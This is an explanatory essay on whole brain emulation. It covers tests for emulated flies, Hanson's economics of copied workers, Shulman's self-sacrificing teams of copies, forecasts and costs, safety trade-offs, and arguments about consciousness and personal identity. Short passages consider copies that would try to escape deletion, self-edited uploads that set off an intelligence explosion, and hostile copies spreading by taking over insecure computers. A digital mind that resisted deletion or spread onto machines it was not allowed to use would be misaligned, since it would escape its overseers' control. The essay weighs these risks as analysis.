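The first test shows whether the wiring matters at all. In the second, the makers should choose the new behavior before they see the results, and it should be harder than steady walking. For example, the third reviewer of the digital sphinx suspected that a worm's wiring would do much worse at navigating by sight.

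Silencing neurons is a stricter test because it checks what causes the behavior. If silencing a certain neuron stops a living fly from grooming, it should stop the copy from grooming too. The copy's internal activity should also match the living fly's. A living fly has a ring of neurons that works like a compass, with a patch of activity that moves around the ring as the fly turns. A script could steer a simulated fly toward a banana without reproducing this activity.

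The last test is the most important for mind uploading. Researchers could teach a fly to avoid a smell, scan its brain, and check whether the copy avoids the smell too, which a copy of an untrained fly should not do. They could also test for existing habits. Even genetically identical flies differ in whether they prefer to turn left or right, and each keeps its preference for days. If researchers recorded this preference in ten flies before scanning them, a model with no information about the individual flies would match all ten by chance only about once in a thousand attempts.

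## Would uploads come first, and should they?

Robin Hanson argued in 1994 that researchers might upload a person before they could design a machine as intelligent as a human, though nobody has uploaded even a fly yet.

### Why copying might be easier than designing

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) compared uploading to porting a program, or translating it to run on a different kind of computer. A programmer who knows the language of an old payroll program can port it line by line without understanding payroll tax, and someone could similarly copy a brain without knowing how it thinks. Hanson expected computers to become powerful enough to run a human mind well before anyone knew how to write one.

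This view came partly from Hanson's nine years as an AI researcher. In *The Age of Em*, a talk on his 2016 book of that name, he also reported asking other researchers how far AI had come toward human abilities in the 20 years or more they had worked on it. They typically said 5–10% of the way, with no sign of acceleration. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

Those answers poorly predicted how fast trained AI would improve. Hanson had suggested that early uploads with crude hands and eyes could do mathematics or write novels, but trained AI did research mathematics first.

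His account of what would happen next is still useful, though, because much of it depends only on skilled workers being cheap to copy.

### What copying would do to wages

Hanson's main example is an uploaded contract lawyer who earns $200 an hour and runs on a computer that costs $20 an hour. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would start with her skills but none of her possessions, and would have to repay a loan for its computer. She may agree if she thinks the copy would still find life worth living.

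The copy then faces the same choice, and so does every later copy. As they compete for work, the price of a contract falls. They can keep making copies until the wage is just above $20, or until they would no longer find such a life worth living. A human lawyer who needs $40 an hour for food and rent can't compete. A few willing lawyers would be enough for this to happen, even if most uploads didn't want copies, and copies of one of them might end up as a large share of all the contract lawyers in the world.

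Uploads could also enter trades that none of them had learned. If plumbing still paid well, a copy could borrow money, train as a plumber and then make more copies of itself. Uploads would take longer to replace humans in jobs that need a body.

According to Hanson, this competition would also change what the typical worker cares about. Lenders would prefer uploads who work hard for little pay and enjoy life anyway, so those uploads would multiply fastest. Many people would refuse to make a copy that would probably run out of money and stop. Others would see the copy's end as no worse than drinking too much at a party and forgetting it, and their attitude would spread.

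Total wealth would still rise, because there would be far more workers. People with shares or land could get richer even as their wages collapsed, while people with only their labor to sell would lose. Hanson thought governments should tax uploads and compensate the losers instead of banning uploading, but he admitted that political systems often fail to arrange such deals.

Uploads might also think faster than people. In one of Hanson's illustrations, an upload runs 260 times as fast as a person and has a body seven millimeters tall, so that its movements can keep up with its thoughts. Waiting a day for a human's reply would feel to it like waiting more than eight months. Fast uploads would therefore do most of their business with each other.

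### Why the economy might double in weeks

It takes about twenty years to raise and educate a worker. A copy of a trained upload would already have its skills, so adding a worker would only require a factory to build the computer to run it. If uploads and their machines could double their numbers every month, the economy would also double monthly and be 4,096 times as large after a year. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) cites Hanson's growth models as suggesting that the economy might double every few weeks or less.

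But mines, power stations and chip factories would all have to double at the same pace. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, djbinder's 2026 memo, uses a forecast in which the world's stock of AI chips grows from the equivalent of 40 million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2026 to 100 million a year later, a doubling about every nine months during an enormous investment boom. For their number to double every few weeks, uploads would have to be much better than people at building factories, or need far fewer chips than the memo estimates.

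Bryan Caplan, another economist, complained on Econlib (2016) that *The Age of Em* did not reason rigorously even from its own premise. The wage argument seems sound if uploads can do the work and copying them is cheap and legal. The forecasts of what uploads would value are more speculative, since they depend on who volunteers first and what lenders want.

### Shulman's teams of copies

The uploads Hanson describes mostly look after their own interests. Carl Shulman thought that groups of copies willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared aim, which he called superorganisms, would do better.

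A team could save an uploaded translator's exact state when she is at her best, rested and not yet bored, and start a new copy from it whenever a letter arrives. Each copy would translate its letter in half an hour, and then the team would delete the copy and use the computer for the next one. For a longer job, the team could let one copy read the background material, save its state, and start the other copies from there. Shulman estimates that reusing saved states might multiply output several times for short tasks. But this works only if the copies accept deletion, because a copy that wanted to go on living would try to escape.

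The same method could improve the workers. A team could teach a subject to thousands of copies in different ways, test them, and start the next round from the best ones. It could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs or brain surgery. Shulman expected most such changes to leave a copy impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help.

Copies could also be unusually loyal. A government could test a saved upload of an official in thousands of staged situations, fill its police force with copies of that upload, and replace each copy before its views had time to change. Such a force could protect a liberal constitution or make a dictatorship permanent. Two hostile countries could use copies to enforce a treaty. Joint teams of copied inspectors would visit both countries and regularly be reset to an earlier saved state, so that they couldn't take secrets home.

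Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, that shared values have greater drawbacks than Shulman supposed. If one copy spends a year working on patents and another spends it on divorces, each learns something useful, but there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind. A team whose members are repeatedly reset to a single saved version loses much of what they learn. Hanson also thought that contracts and property rights could provide most of the benefits of shared values. For example, an upload could agree before being copied that the copy's life will end when its money runs out.

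Hanson's reply is a good reason to doubt that one superorganism would take over the world. People already cooperate in large groups mainly through laws and trade, without sharing all their values. But no human group has been able to restore its members to their earlier opinions, so history is a weaker guide here than he suggests. The contracts he describes would also allow short-lived copies.

### How uploads could start an intelligence explosion

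Editing an uploaded researcher's simulated brain might make the upload cleverer than the original person, because a team could find improvements by trial and error without understanding why they worked. Copying the upload, running it faster or using a better scan would not have this effect.

Suppose a team makes 1,000 copies of a good researcher and changes each one slightly. Most get worse, but one gets 1% better at research, and the team uses it for the next round. After 70 such rounds, the best copy is about twice as good as the original (1.01⁷⁰ ≈ 2). If each round takes a month of the copies' time, the whole process takes almost six years at human speed, or 14 months at five times human speed. The improved copies could then design better experiments or a better kind of mind, which would start the feedback loop.

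The example assumes that another 1% is always available, which Thorstad disputes for AI in general. It also needs a lot of compute. At the memo's central estimate of 20,000 chips per emulation, 1,000 copies would need 20 million chips, half the world's stock at the end of 2026. Running 200,000 copies, as the fictional company in *AI 2027* does with its AI programmer, would take four billion chips. The researchers also couldn't use the chips they run on for their experiments.

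### Forecast dates

In October 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'*. Digg reported in November that his co-founder Shane Legg gave a 65% chance to "Minimal AGI" before 2028, by which Legg roughly means an AI that can do the intellectual tasks people typically can. Both work for a company that sells AI, but Lifland and colleagues, who don't, also expect that in 2027 AI will be able to replace a company's researchers.

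Forecasts put uploading much later. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) simulated 100,000 futures, drawing random values in each for the detail an emulation needs, the project's budget, the future price of computing, and the time needed for scanning and neuroscience. Emulation arrived when the last requirement was met. Of the futures in which it arrived, half had it by 2064 and 2.4% had it before 2040. Sandberg warned that the results largely reflect his guesses about the inputs.

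The median answer to *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, is November 2073, with a range from 2042 to 2207.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | Minimal AGI | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028–2029 |
| Schons | First human emulation | Late 2040s, if all goes well |
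| Sandberg | First human emulation, if it ever happens | Median 2064 |
| Metaculus | Full human emulation | Median 2073 |
| Survey of neuroscientists | First human emulation | Median around 2125 |

Even if Hassabis and Legg are 15 years too optimistic, AI would come before the earliest of these dates for emulation. The 434 forecasters who answered Metaculus' question *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016) give emulation a 1% chance of being the first route to human-level digital intelligence. The philosopher Brad Saad (2025) describes progress on detailed brain emulation as modest compared with progress in deep learning, the method behind current AI.

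The gap goes beyond the dates, because the first emulation may not be of a specific person. In his essay for Asimov Press, Schons expects researchers to combine data from many brains, which would produce a generic human brain without one person's memories. That brain might have no profession, so it would lack the knowledge of contract law that makes Hanson's lawyer worth copying.

### How soon uploads could follow human-level AI

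Very capable AI could bring the later dates in the table forward. It could trace neurons, choose experiments and write better simulations. But djbinder's memo argues that uploads would still take about a year or more, because the remaining work is physical and most of it has to happen in order:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Measure how neurons and synapses change as they learn | 3–12 months |
| Scan and emulate a mouse, and compare its behavior with the original's | 2–4 months |
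| Scan and reconstruct a human brain | 2–4 months |
| Total | 7–20 months |

Even a superintelligence would have to wait for each batch of neurons to mature in a dish, and the mouse emulation depends on the results. Because the scan destroys the brain, a team that failed to record an important molecule could not scan the same brain again. The memo suggests that a careful team might test its methods on monkeys first. It estimates that the whole process would take about six months if almost everything works the first time, and could easily take more than a year.

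The estimate above is for how fast uploading could happen if someone spent billions of dollars on it. The 76 forecasters who answered will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* (2024) gave a 1% chance that it will have happened by then. That looks too low if superintelligence arrives within those five years and people badly want to be uploaded. It looks more reasonable if AI improves slowly, or if few people will pay for an uploaded worker that AI has already made unnecessary.

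### The price of an hour's work

Hanson's scenario begins when running a copy costs less than hiring a person. The memo prices the 20,000 chips at about $2 an hour each, or $40,000 an hour for one emulation. At the top speed of about five times a person's, each hour of rental would buy five hours of work:

$40,000 / 5 = $8,000 per hour of work

djbinder compares this with a senior professional who costs $200 an hour.

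| Chips | Cost per hour of work at human speed | At five times human speed | Compared with a $200-an-hour worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $20,000 | $4,000 | 20–100 times as expensive |
| 20,000 | $40,000 | $8,000 | 40–200 times |
| 40,000 | $80,000 | $16,000 | 80–400 times |

On the central estimate, costs would have to fall by a factor of 40 to 200 for the emulation to compete with that professional, and by a factor of 400 to 2,000 for it to compete with someone who costs $20 an hour. If the price of computing halved every two years, this would take about 11 to 15 years for the professional and 17 to 22 years for the cheaper worker. Sandberg estimated that emulations would start to compete with people at roughly $1 million each, which is $23 an hour before electricity if spread over five years of constant use.

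The supply of chips would also limit the early effects. All the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run 2,000 emulations. With 1% of those chips, there would be 20 emulations, too few to have a visible effect on wages.

The 41 forecasters who answered Metaculus' *If and when the first whole human brain is successfully emulated* (2019) gave a median estimate of $7,620 for running an emulation for one subjective hour, very close to the memo's figure at top speed. This only weakly supports the memo's figure, because their estimates range from $138 to $381,000 and most forecasts put the first emulation decades away, when chips should be much cheaper.

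By the 2060s, then, the cost of chips might no longer be an obstacle, but cheaper chips would also make AI cheaper. The 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. Such a model can write a 2,000-word memo for less than ten cents, whereas an emulation that took three hours at human speed would cost $120,000. Hanson expected the age of uploads to end when human-level AI became available at a competitive price. If AI comes first, that age may never begin, although cheap copies of AI could lower wages in the same way.

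Uploads might become much cheaper if developers trained a smaller neural network to imitate one. Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate of the compute needed to match the brain's abilities is 10¹⁵ operations a second, 1/600 of the memo's figure for an efficient emulation. If memory needs fell as much, the $40,000 would become about $67. But the result would be a simulation rather than an emulation. djbinder thinks such a network could imitate the next few seconds of someone's behavior, but is much less confident that it could imitate how a person's beliefs develop over years. Collecting the training data might also mean running a person through those years.

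### Can people trust an upload?

The main safety argument for uploading first is that a faithful copy of a decent person would start out with that person's values, so nobody would have to work out how to give those values to a machine. The copy could think quickly, work alongside other copies, and help build safe AI. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon argued that emulation might help in this way but would not be a stable stopping point.

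Another argument is that fast uploads would have more time to think between one generation of computers and the next. If they ran five times as fast as people, two years between new chips would feel like ten to them. They might use the extra time to understand AI better before anyone could build it by brute force, but they might also use it to write more code.

But a copy of a trustworthy person might not stay trustworthy. No one has ever lived as software, able to copy themselves and change how their own mind works. Small errors in the emulation could also alter the copy's judgment. djbinder warns that an upload might be "effectively drunk or insane" and doubts that people should trust uploads more than AI, since developers can inspect an AI's workings more easily and will have spent far more effort testing it. But being easier to inspect doesn't guarantee that an AI has good values, and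 it is unclear whether uploads or AI would be safer.

Other people could change an upload as well. Hanson imagined pirates stealing one copy and torturing millions of duplicates into working for them. Shulman expected competition to push owners toward edits that raised output but risked insanity or a change of values. Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* describes a possible outcome in which competition among uploads has eliminated happiness and even conscious experience. A careful government could test the first uploads and restrict editing, but it would have to enforce the rules everywhere, because one permissive country could make as many altered copies as its chips could run.

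### Could partial knowledge of the brain be dangerous?

Researchers would learn to emulate parts of the brain long before they could emulate all of it. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI companies would use this partial knowledge to build more powerful AI.

A laboratory might work out how the brain forms a new concept from only two or three examples but know little about what makes people kind. An AI company could use that discovery at once, but a trustworthy upload would also require an understanding of kindness. If the laboratory filled the gaps in its emulation with machine learning, the result might be more capable but less human. According to the post, a complete and faithful upload would be very valuable, but a project is much more likely to get between 5% and 95% of the way there and do harm as a result.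 Secrecy might not help, because such a large project would be hard to hide for years.

Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports that Randal Koene and Anders Sandberg concluded in a discussion that work on scanning need not help AI much, because researchers can improve scanning without learning much about the brain's algorithms. The history of AI so far supports this. djbinder's memo lists the main innovations behind modern AI and finds that neuroscience strongly influenced only two, the original idea of a neural network and a type of network used for images. The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by about a day.

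The post replies that neuroscience has contributed little because it hasn't got far yet. That may be true, and coming close to a working human emulation would require learning far more about the brain. But the danger that this knowledge leads to human-level AI shrinks as AI improves by other means. If AI reaches the human level in the next few years, knowledge of the brain gained in the 2040s can't have caused it.

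### Two transitions instead of one

Bostrom raised another problem in *Superintelligence* (2014). If uploads came first, someone would probably still build a more capable AI later, so people would have to survive two dangerous transitions instead of one. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of the book, lists emulation as one of five routes to superintelligence that Bostrom considers, and developing emulation first would leave the other four open.

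Suppose the arrival of advanced AI has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe if there are no uploads, and that the arrival of uploads has a 10% chance of its own. If uploads reduced the later risk from AI to 5%, the chance of getting through both would be

0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855

This is better than 0.8, the chance without uploads. But if uploads reduced the risk from AI only to 15%, the chance would be 0.765, which is worse. With these numbers, uploading first is safer only if it cuts the risk from AI almost in half, to about 11%. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the example shows why making AI somewhat safer isn't enough.

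### Sooner or later?

Eckersley and Sandberg concluded in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014) that if emulation is going to happen, sooner is probably safer. If computers were still slow and expensive, the first uploads would be few and slow, and society would have time to adjust. If the neuroscience succeeded only after computers had become very cheap, millions of fast copies could appear almost at once. In Sandberg's model, neuroscience is the last requirement to be met in 35% of cases, and the jump could be largest in these cases. They look more likely now than in 2014, since computers are already close to powerful enough and the biological data are missing.

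Hanson also opposed delaying uploads, because he thought delay would make the change more sudden and more unequal. If computers were already cheap when the first uploads were made, billions of copies of the first few dozen might take nearly every job before anyone else could compete.

Eckersley and Sandberg also thought computer security would matter a great deal. An upload can run only where someone has paid for it or allowed it if owners can protect their computers, but hostile copies could spread without buying any chips if attackers can easily take over other people's machines. They tentatively favored open research on the assumption that defenders can win, but thought openness might be more dangerous if computers can't be made secure.

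These are reasons to prefer early uploading to late uploading. They don't show that uploading could overtake AI. djbinder sees a realistic chance of that only if governments agree to a long worldwide pause on AI, and estimates what $100 million of emulation research would then be worth. The memo gives a 10% chance that uploads would offer a safety benefit nothing cheaper could provide, and a 10% chance that politics would allow such a pause. The money would bring uploads forward by about nine days, and there is perhaps a 0.3% chance that the pause would collapse in exactly those days. If having uploads in time cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by ten percentage points, the expected benefit would be

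0.1 × 0.1 × 0.003 × 0.1 = 0.000003

or three in a million. All of these inputs are guesses. But even if the chance of a pause were 50%, the answer would be only 15 in a million, because the money would save so little time.

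## Would an emulated brain be conscious?

Hanson's forecasts don't depend on whether emulations would be conscious, because an emulated lawyer could draft contracts even if she felt nothing. The answer matters much more to anyone who hopes to live on as an emulation or has to decide how to treat one.

Here, a system is conscious if it has experiences or, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, if there is "something it is like" to be that system. Having a headache feels like something, while being a stone presumably does not. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) distinguishes consciousness from intelligence, which is about what a system can do. Being conscious is also different from behaving as if conscious. A doll that cries when dropped is not in pain, and a patient who is paralyzed but awake during surgery may be in terrible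 pain and show no sign of it.

No instrument detects consciousness, and even a full description of a brain may not show whether it is conscious. Chalmers (2014) illustrates this in *Mind Uploading* with Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a neuroscientist in a black-and-white room. She knows every physical fact about color vision but doesn't know what it is like to see red. Similarly, engineers might know everything about how an emulation works and still not know whether it feels anything.

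Philosophers disagree about what kind of system can be conscious. According to *functionalism*, whether a system is conscious depends on how its parts affect one another, not on what they are made of. According to biological theories, only a biological system can be conscious. Chalmers is a functionalist on this point.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, imagines himself at a basketball game with a throbbing headache, watching players in bright red and yellow uniforms. Someone replaces his neurons one at a time with silicon chips until no neurons are left. Each chip responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did, so he behaves as before and goes on talking about the bright uniforms. In a later version, a computer takes over each neuron's work by radio, so the process ends with an emulation.

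The argument then goes:

1. Working equivalents could replace the neurons one by one.
2. If the final system is not conscious, experience must either vanish suddenly along the way or fade.
3. It would not vanish suddenly.
4. It would not fade.
5. So the final system is conscious.

If experience vanished suddenly as neurons were replaced one by one, replacing a single neuron could end a rich experience, and swapping the original back would restore it. That neuron could then be replaced bit by bit, until changing a few molecules was enough to end the experience. Chalmers points out that no known fundamental law of nature has a jump like this.

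To rule out fading, Chalmers describes a man called Joe, whose brain is half silicon. Joe sees dull pink uniforms where Chalmers saw bright red ones, and has a slight twinge where Chalmers had a headache. But Joe still says that the uniforms are bright and his head is throbbing, and as far as his brain's workings show, he believes it. He is thinking clearly but is wrong about almost everything he experiences. People do lose consciousness gradually when they fall asleep, but they also respond less, and they don't insist that they are wide awake. Some blind patients deny that they are blind, but unlike Joe, they have impaired reasoning.

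This would show that the silicon brain has experiences, but it might see blue where the original saw red. Chalmers has a second argument against that possibility. If the experience changes from red to blue over the whole series, there must be two stages that differ in at most a tenth of the brain but have noticeably different experiences. Surgeons could install the silicon version of that tenth as a backup, with a switch between the two. The patient would see an apple change color each time someone flipped the switch, yet would not notice any change.

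Chalmers offers these as arguments from plausibility, not proofs. In his 2012 reply to critics, he points out that they show at most that brains and their working equivalents are equally conscious. They don't explain why either is conscious.

### Which step the critics reject

Seth and the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao doubt step 1. Neurons use nitric oxide, for example, which passes freely through cell membranes, so a chip would have to detect it in an enormous number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire to prevent a build-up of harmful chemicals from their metabolism, and a chip has no metabolism.

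Chalmers replies that his principle covers only systems that work in the same way as a brain. If silicon can't do that, the principle isn't false, but it doesn't help decide whether a silicon system is conscious. The objection is strongest against brains that are part neuron and part chip. A complete emulation has no real nitric oxide to detect, because its simulated cells exchange only simulated chemicals. But if the mixed brains couldn't work, there would be no series of small steps from the brain to the emulation. Chalmers would say it is arbitrary for consciousness to carry over only where gradual replacement is practical.

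Mogensen rejects step 2 in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025). Suppose that loudspeakers replace the singers in a choir one at a time, each playing exactly what its singer would have sung. The music never gets fainter, but at some point it becomes unclear whether a choir is singing, and by the end one plainly isn't. Mogensen suggests that an experience might be a pattern of activity across a whole brain. If so, it would be indeterminate whether Joe had the full, vivid experience or none at all, but he would not have a faint one.

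This response avoids both sudden loss and fading, but many people will find it hard to accept that there could be no definite answer to whether someone's head hurts. It also assumes that experience depends on brain activity as a whole, which Mogensen calls the response's greatest weakness.

Searle and another philosopher, Ned Block, object to step 4 in different ways. In a 1992 passage that Chalmers quotes, Searle imagines a patient who realizes he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." The patient is right about his experience but can't report it. Chalmers answers that nothing in the brain could be producing the patient's horror, because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before and Searle doesn't think the chips can have thoughts. Chalmers's answer seems right, unless thoughts can change while everything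 the brain does stays the same.

Block's objection is harder to answer. If consciousness depends on neurons, then Joe's ability to judge his own experience is failing, even though every part of his brain does its job. Anyone who calls him perfectly rational because he functions normally is assuming that only functioning matters. Mogensen finds this objection understandable but suspects the argument could be repaired, since Joe's situation is bizarre on any view. The argument therefore makes it harder to deny that a working silicon brain is conscious, but someone already convinced that neurons matter can accept Joe's bizarre situation and still deny it.

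### Simulated rain

Searle also argued that simulating a process does not produce it, a point Seth takes up in his essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*. A simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet, and a simulated stomach digests nothing. On this view, an emulation would calculate what neurons do but would not feel pain.

Chalmers replies that some things do survive simulation. A simulated computer really computes, and a calculator app really adds. Something survives if it consists in a pattern of causes and effects, as computing does, but not if it consists in a particular material, as wetness does. If the replacement argument works, consciousness also consists in such a pattern and would survive simulation.

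Seth agrees that a simulation produces the real thing when the thing is itself a computation. The comparison with simulated rain therefore can't settle whether an emulated brain would be conscious, because anyone who makes it is already assuming that the right computation isn't enough for consciousness. People who expect an emulation to be conscious are assuming the opposite.

Searle also found functionalism's consequences strange, since it implies that a system of water pipes with the right organization could in principle be conscious. Chalmers accepts this. He even imagines tiny people replacing the neurons, and then fewer and fewer people doing the work, until one person does it all with notes on paper. In his view, the experiences would belong to the whole system, not to that person. Most people find this absurd, but it would also seem absurd that a hundred billion cells could produce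 a headache if we didn't know that they do.

### Integrated information theory

According to integrated information theory (IIT), consciousness depends on the physical causes and effects inside a system, and on how far they form a whole that doesn't break down into independent parts. The theory measures this integration with a quantity called Φ (phi). If two lamps are wired so that each copies what the other did a moment ago, each affects the other, and the pair has some integration. If the second lamp copies the first but doesn't affect it, Φ is zero.

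IIT also implies that any network in which signals run only forward is unconscious. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) explains that such a network can reproduce any pattern of inputs and outputs. If IIT is right, an unconscious machine could therefore behave exactly like a conscious one.

In *Consciousness* (2014), Giulio Tononi, who developed the theory, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch use it to argue that a perfect simulation of a brain would not be conscious, just as a simulation of a giant star does not bend the space around the computer. The computer does have physical causes and effects of its own. But each of its components connects directly to only a few others, so Tononi and Koch suspect that the computer would break up into many tiny units, each with very little Φ.

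*What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that an ordinary computer would not be conscious whatever software it ran, but that a silicon brain would be if its physical causal structure were very similar to a natural brain's. So the same emulated person might be conscious on a machine with a physical unit for every neuron but feel nothing on ordinary AI chips.

A functionalist can use this against IIT by restarting the replacement argument from the silicon brain. Engineers move the work of a few units at a time onto an ordinary processor, while the system goes on describing a bright, noisy basketball game. According to IIT, the system's experience must disappear at some point during the process, which raises the same problem as Joe's case.

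Another objection, the unfolding argument, dates from 2019. Researchers test theories of consciousness largely by asking people what they experience. A forward-only copy of a person's brain would give the same answers as the person, so no test of this kind could confirm that the copy was unconscious. Defenders of IIT reply that consciousness depends on what a system is, not what it does. That may be true, but it leaves them little way to check their claim about computers. Tononi and Koch also have not calculated Φ for a real computer running an emulation. Chalmers has publicly asked why, according to the theory, an ordinary computer couldn't be conscious.

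### Seth's case that life matters

Seth starts from the idea that the brain perceives by predicting its sensory signals and correcting its predictions when they are wrong, and that what we experience is its current best guess. The brain also predicts conditions in the body, such as the level of oxygen in the blood, mainly to keep them within safe limits. Seth thinks emotions and moods are how this regulation feels, which would explain why they feel good or bad.

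Every cell also works to stay alive by constantly rebuilding its own parts, which a computer doesn't do. Seth connects this self-maintenance to the brain's predictions through the free energy principle, a disputed mathematical theory in which staying alive and correcting predictions both minimize the same quantity. If conscious experience arises from this activity, a computer that only simulates the activity would have no experience.

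He does not think that every living thing is conscious, or that life has to be based on carbon. He admits that his case is not conclusive and that most people who study the question disagree with him.

A functionalist could accept nearly all of this. An emulation with a simulated body would also predict its blood oxygen and act to keep it steady. Seth would say that the oxygen isn't real and nothing is at stake, but this repeats the dispute about simulated rain. Seth also allows that an apparent property of living material might turn out to be a pattern of organization at a finer scale. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's paper, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things.

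Seth also notes that everything people agree is conscious is alive. But all of these things are also made of carbon, and he doesn't conclude that carbon is necessary. His account does more to explain why human experience is the way it is than to show what any conscious system would need.

### Mandelbaum's assessment

In *Everything and More* (2022), Eric Mandelbaum concludes that there is good reason to doubt that uploading a connectome would reproduce a person's mind. He compares three theories of consciousness. According to the higher-order thought theory, a mental state is conscious when the person has a thought about it. According to the global workspace theory, it is conscious when it is available to many other processes, such as speech and reasoning. An emulation could meet either condition. According to the biological theory, which Block defends, consciousness requires the brain's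 own electrical and chemical machinery.

Block's evidence includes an experiment in which people briefly saw three rows of four letters. They could name only three or four of the twelve. But if a signal after the letters vanished indicated which row to report, they could name three or four letters from whichever row it was. Block infers that they had consciously seen all the letters but could report only some of them. If so, being conscious of something is not the same as being able to report it.

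That is an argument against the global workspace theory, though other philosophers interpret the experiment differently. It is a much weaker argument that an emulation would be unconscious, because a detailed emulation would also reproduce whatever holds the unreported letters.

Mandelbaum's other evidence is the chemistry that a connectome leaves out, such as the effects of serotonin and dopamine on mood and motivation. He concludes that we have to choose between the biological theory and a version of functionalism that includes processes below the level of neurons, perhaps as far down as molecules. Emulations may never be conscious if the biological theory is right, but they could be under this kind of functionalism if researchers copied far more than the wiring.

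Robin Hanson responded in *J. Phil. Critique of Ems* that two of the paper's three main claims were true but long known, and the third was false. Emulation researchers already accept that wiring alone isn't enough.

Mandelbaum also argues that unconscious uploads might be useless. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so uploads without feelings might have no desires. Many philosophers think beliefs require desires, so the uploads might have no beliefs either. They would then be giant calculators that nobody knew how to control. This is a problem for a copy that leaves out the chemistry of motivation. But if an emulation reproduced the effects of dopamine accurately, it would work just as the original did, whether or not it felt anything. Trained AI already does research mathematics, even though nobody has settled whether it has feelings.

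### An emulation that runs slowly or stops

An emulation running at a thousandth of normal speed would take almost a week to get through a ten-minute headache. On Chalmers's view, the headache should feel the same, because he defines functional organization by how each state depends on earlier ones, regardless of how long each step takes. Like the inhabitants of Hutter's sped-up world, the emulation would notice the change in speed only if it observed the outside world.

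Seth sees this indifference to time as a sign that something is missing. An algorithm is the same whether its steps are a microsecond or a million years apart, but a brain has to keep working against decay from moment to moment. Functionalists have a partial answer, because slowing the brain, body and surroundings equally preserves the relative timing of every spike and chemical signal, but this doesn't address Seth's point about metabolism. If IIT is right, speed is irrelevant because an ordinary computer lacks the structure consciousness requires, however fast it runs.

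Suppose the owner saves the emulation while it is in the middle of a sentence, turns the computer off and restarts it a year later. A functionalist would say that the emulation has no experiences during that year, because it isn't running, and that it then finishes its sentence without feeling any gap. People under general anesthesia lose hours in a similar way.

Unlike a living brain, an emulation could be paused for a year and then resumed. That difference alone can't rule out a conscious emulation, because life can sometimes be paused too. Clinics freeze human embryos for years, and some later grow into healthy children. Seth could reply that a frozen embryo is still the same living material, whereas a paused emulation exists only as a file.

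Integrated information theory (IIT) has the oddest implication. It counts inactive parts as well as active ones, because the inactive parts could have acted. A brain-like machine that had gone completely quiet but could still respond might therefore be conscious during the pause.

### An emulation that says it is conscious

Suppose that an emulation of a nurse wakes up and says that its head hurts. A faithful copy would say this whether Chalmers or Seth is right, so we can't use its words to decide between them. Chalmers expects that few people would seriously doubt the consciousness of friends and relatives whose brains had been partly replaced. He is probably right about what people would believe, but Seth warns that the impression of consciousness may be like an optical illusion, which persists even when we know better.

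Even so, the emulation's testimony deserves more weight than a language model's. Reichert notes in *Is biology necessary for consciousness?* that language models learn to imitate human writing, which includes many descriptions of headaches. A model's training would therefore be enough to explain why it reported a headache, whether or not it felt any pain.

The emulation complains of headaches because it runs copies of the processes that made the nurse complain, not because anyone trained it to. Whatever connected her words to her pain is probably there too, unless that connection requires living cells or a particular physical structure. A critic therefore needs a theory like Seth's or IIT to dismiss what the emulation says, but can discount what the language model says by pointing to its training data. The language model's statements are poor evidence either way about whether it is conscious.

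The emulation's reports could also reveal a bad copy. If the emulation said colors looked gray or food had no taste, its makers would know they had missed something.

The weight the testimony deserves also depends on how the team built the emulation. If they filled gaps in the scan with a neural network trained on recordings of the nurse's conversations, that network might be producing the complaint by imitation. The team could check by tracing the complaint back through the simulated brain. If the regions that process pain were active, and silencing them stopped the complaint, it would at least have the same kind of cause as the nurse's own complaints did.

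## Would the person survive, and what would be owed to the copy?

Suppose the emulated nurse is conscious, and call the original nurse Nadia. The emulation remembers Nadia's first night shift and worries about Nadia's mother, but it might still not be Nadia. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has all the same experiences, but isn't him. If someone killed Chalmers, the twin's survival might be some consolation, but Chalmers would still be dead. So even if emulations are conscious, the people they copy may not survive.

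The answer may depend on the method:

- *Destructive uploading* destroys the brain in order to scan it, as slicing does.
- *Non-destructive uploading* leaves the brain unharmed. No known method could record a living human brain in enough detail.
- *Gradual uploading* replaces the neurons one at a time, as in the argument about Joe, until a computer does all of the brain's work.

### The duplication problem

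Suppose Nadia has a non-destructive scan on Monday and goes home. On Tuesday the clinic starts the copy. Nadia is still in her kitchen, so the copy seems to be somebody else. Chalmers turns this kind of case into an argument against destructive uploading:

1. After non-destructive uploading, the copy is not Nadia.
2. If the copy is not Nadia in that case, it is not Nadia after destructive uploading either.
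3. So Nadia does not survive destructive uploading.

The second premise is plausible because the clinic loads the same information onto the same computer in both cases. It is hard to see how destroying Nadia's brain could turn a copy of her into her.

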